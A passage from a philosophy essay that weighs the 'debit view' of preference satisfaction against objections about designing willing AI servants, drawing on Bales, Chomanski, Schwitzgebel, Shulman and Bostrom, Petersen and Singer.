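Bales considers servants that want to serve, enjoy it and could leave at any time. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, because all their desires would derive from somebody else's and would have been given to them to suit their makers. They would vacuum, for example, only because some human wanted a clean room. Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, also opposes creating such servants. According to Schwitzgebel, the objection is that their makers would show the vice of manipulativeness.

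Bales can accept the neutrality claim. He grants for the sake of argument that a servant's joyful life might be better for it than no life at all, but replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. In one of his examples, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier. In another, taken from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple has a child in order to sell it into slavery, though the child's life will be better than no life at all.

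These cases are stronger objections to Petersen than to the debit view. The wife presumably wants to choose her own dinner, and the enslaved child will want to be free, so on the debit view each act leaves a debit. But a perfectly willing servant has no such wish to thwart. Singer counts the desires a being would have if it were calm and fully informed, but this doesn't reveal a debit either, because a designer could make the servant's wish to serve survive any amount of information. Whether creating the servant is wrong then depends on whether autonomy matters for a being that would never miss it. Bales thinks it does, but he acknowledges that he may be projecting human concerns onto machines.

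### Desires made to order

The willing servant suggests a more general objection, that the debit view is too permissive. If a developer can choose what a system wants, she can avoid debits by making its desires fit whatever she plans to do with it. For example, she could make a system that wants to be deleted on the day she plans to delete it. Schwitzgebel discusses a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten and recommends parts of itself to diners, and he imagines a humanlike mind that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. On the debit view, creating either being incurs no debit if it gets what it wants.

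Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry about politics. They ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer digital minds so precisely that they consent to privileges for humans, and compare this to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. On the debit view, creating minds that consent in this way leaves no debit, provided the arrangement frustrates none of their other wishes.

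A defender of the debit view can reply that the total view and the prior-existence view are more permissive. If the cow's wish to be eaten has a strength of 10, satisfying it scores +10 on the total view, which would be a reason to breed as many of these cows as we could. On the prior-existence view, the cow's preferences don't count when we decide whether to create it, even if we know they will be frustrated. On the debit view, the contentment of a billion servants doesn't justify making them, so a company would have to show that they satisfy wishes somebody already had.

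Designing desires may also be more complicated in practice than in these examples. Petersen stresses that his robots come into existence with their desires, since brainwashing a robot by replacing humanlike desires it already had would thwart those earlier desires. Bales notes that systems built by machine learning might undergo something like this brainwashing if their desires change during training. Suppose a half-trained system already has 50 preferences that matter, and further training replaces them with 100 that its owners will satisfy. If desires still count after someone has removed them, a debit of 50 remains even when the owners satisfy all 100 new preferences.

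These replies show that the debit view does not permit everything a designer might do, but they do not fully answer the objection. If a developer must choose between a mind that wants only to fold shirts and one that cares about justice and will sometimes be disappointed, the debit view still favours the first. On his 2011 view, Singer could count the second mind's love, knowledge or pleasure in its favour, but Fehige could not.
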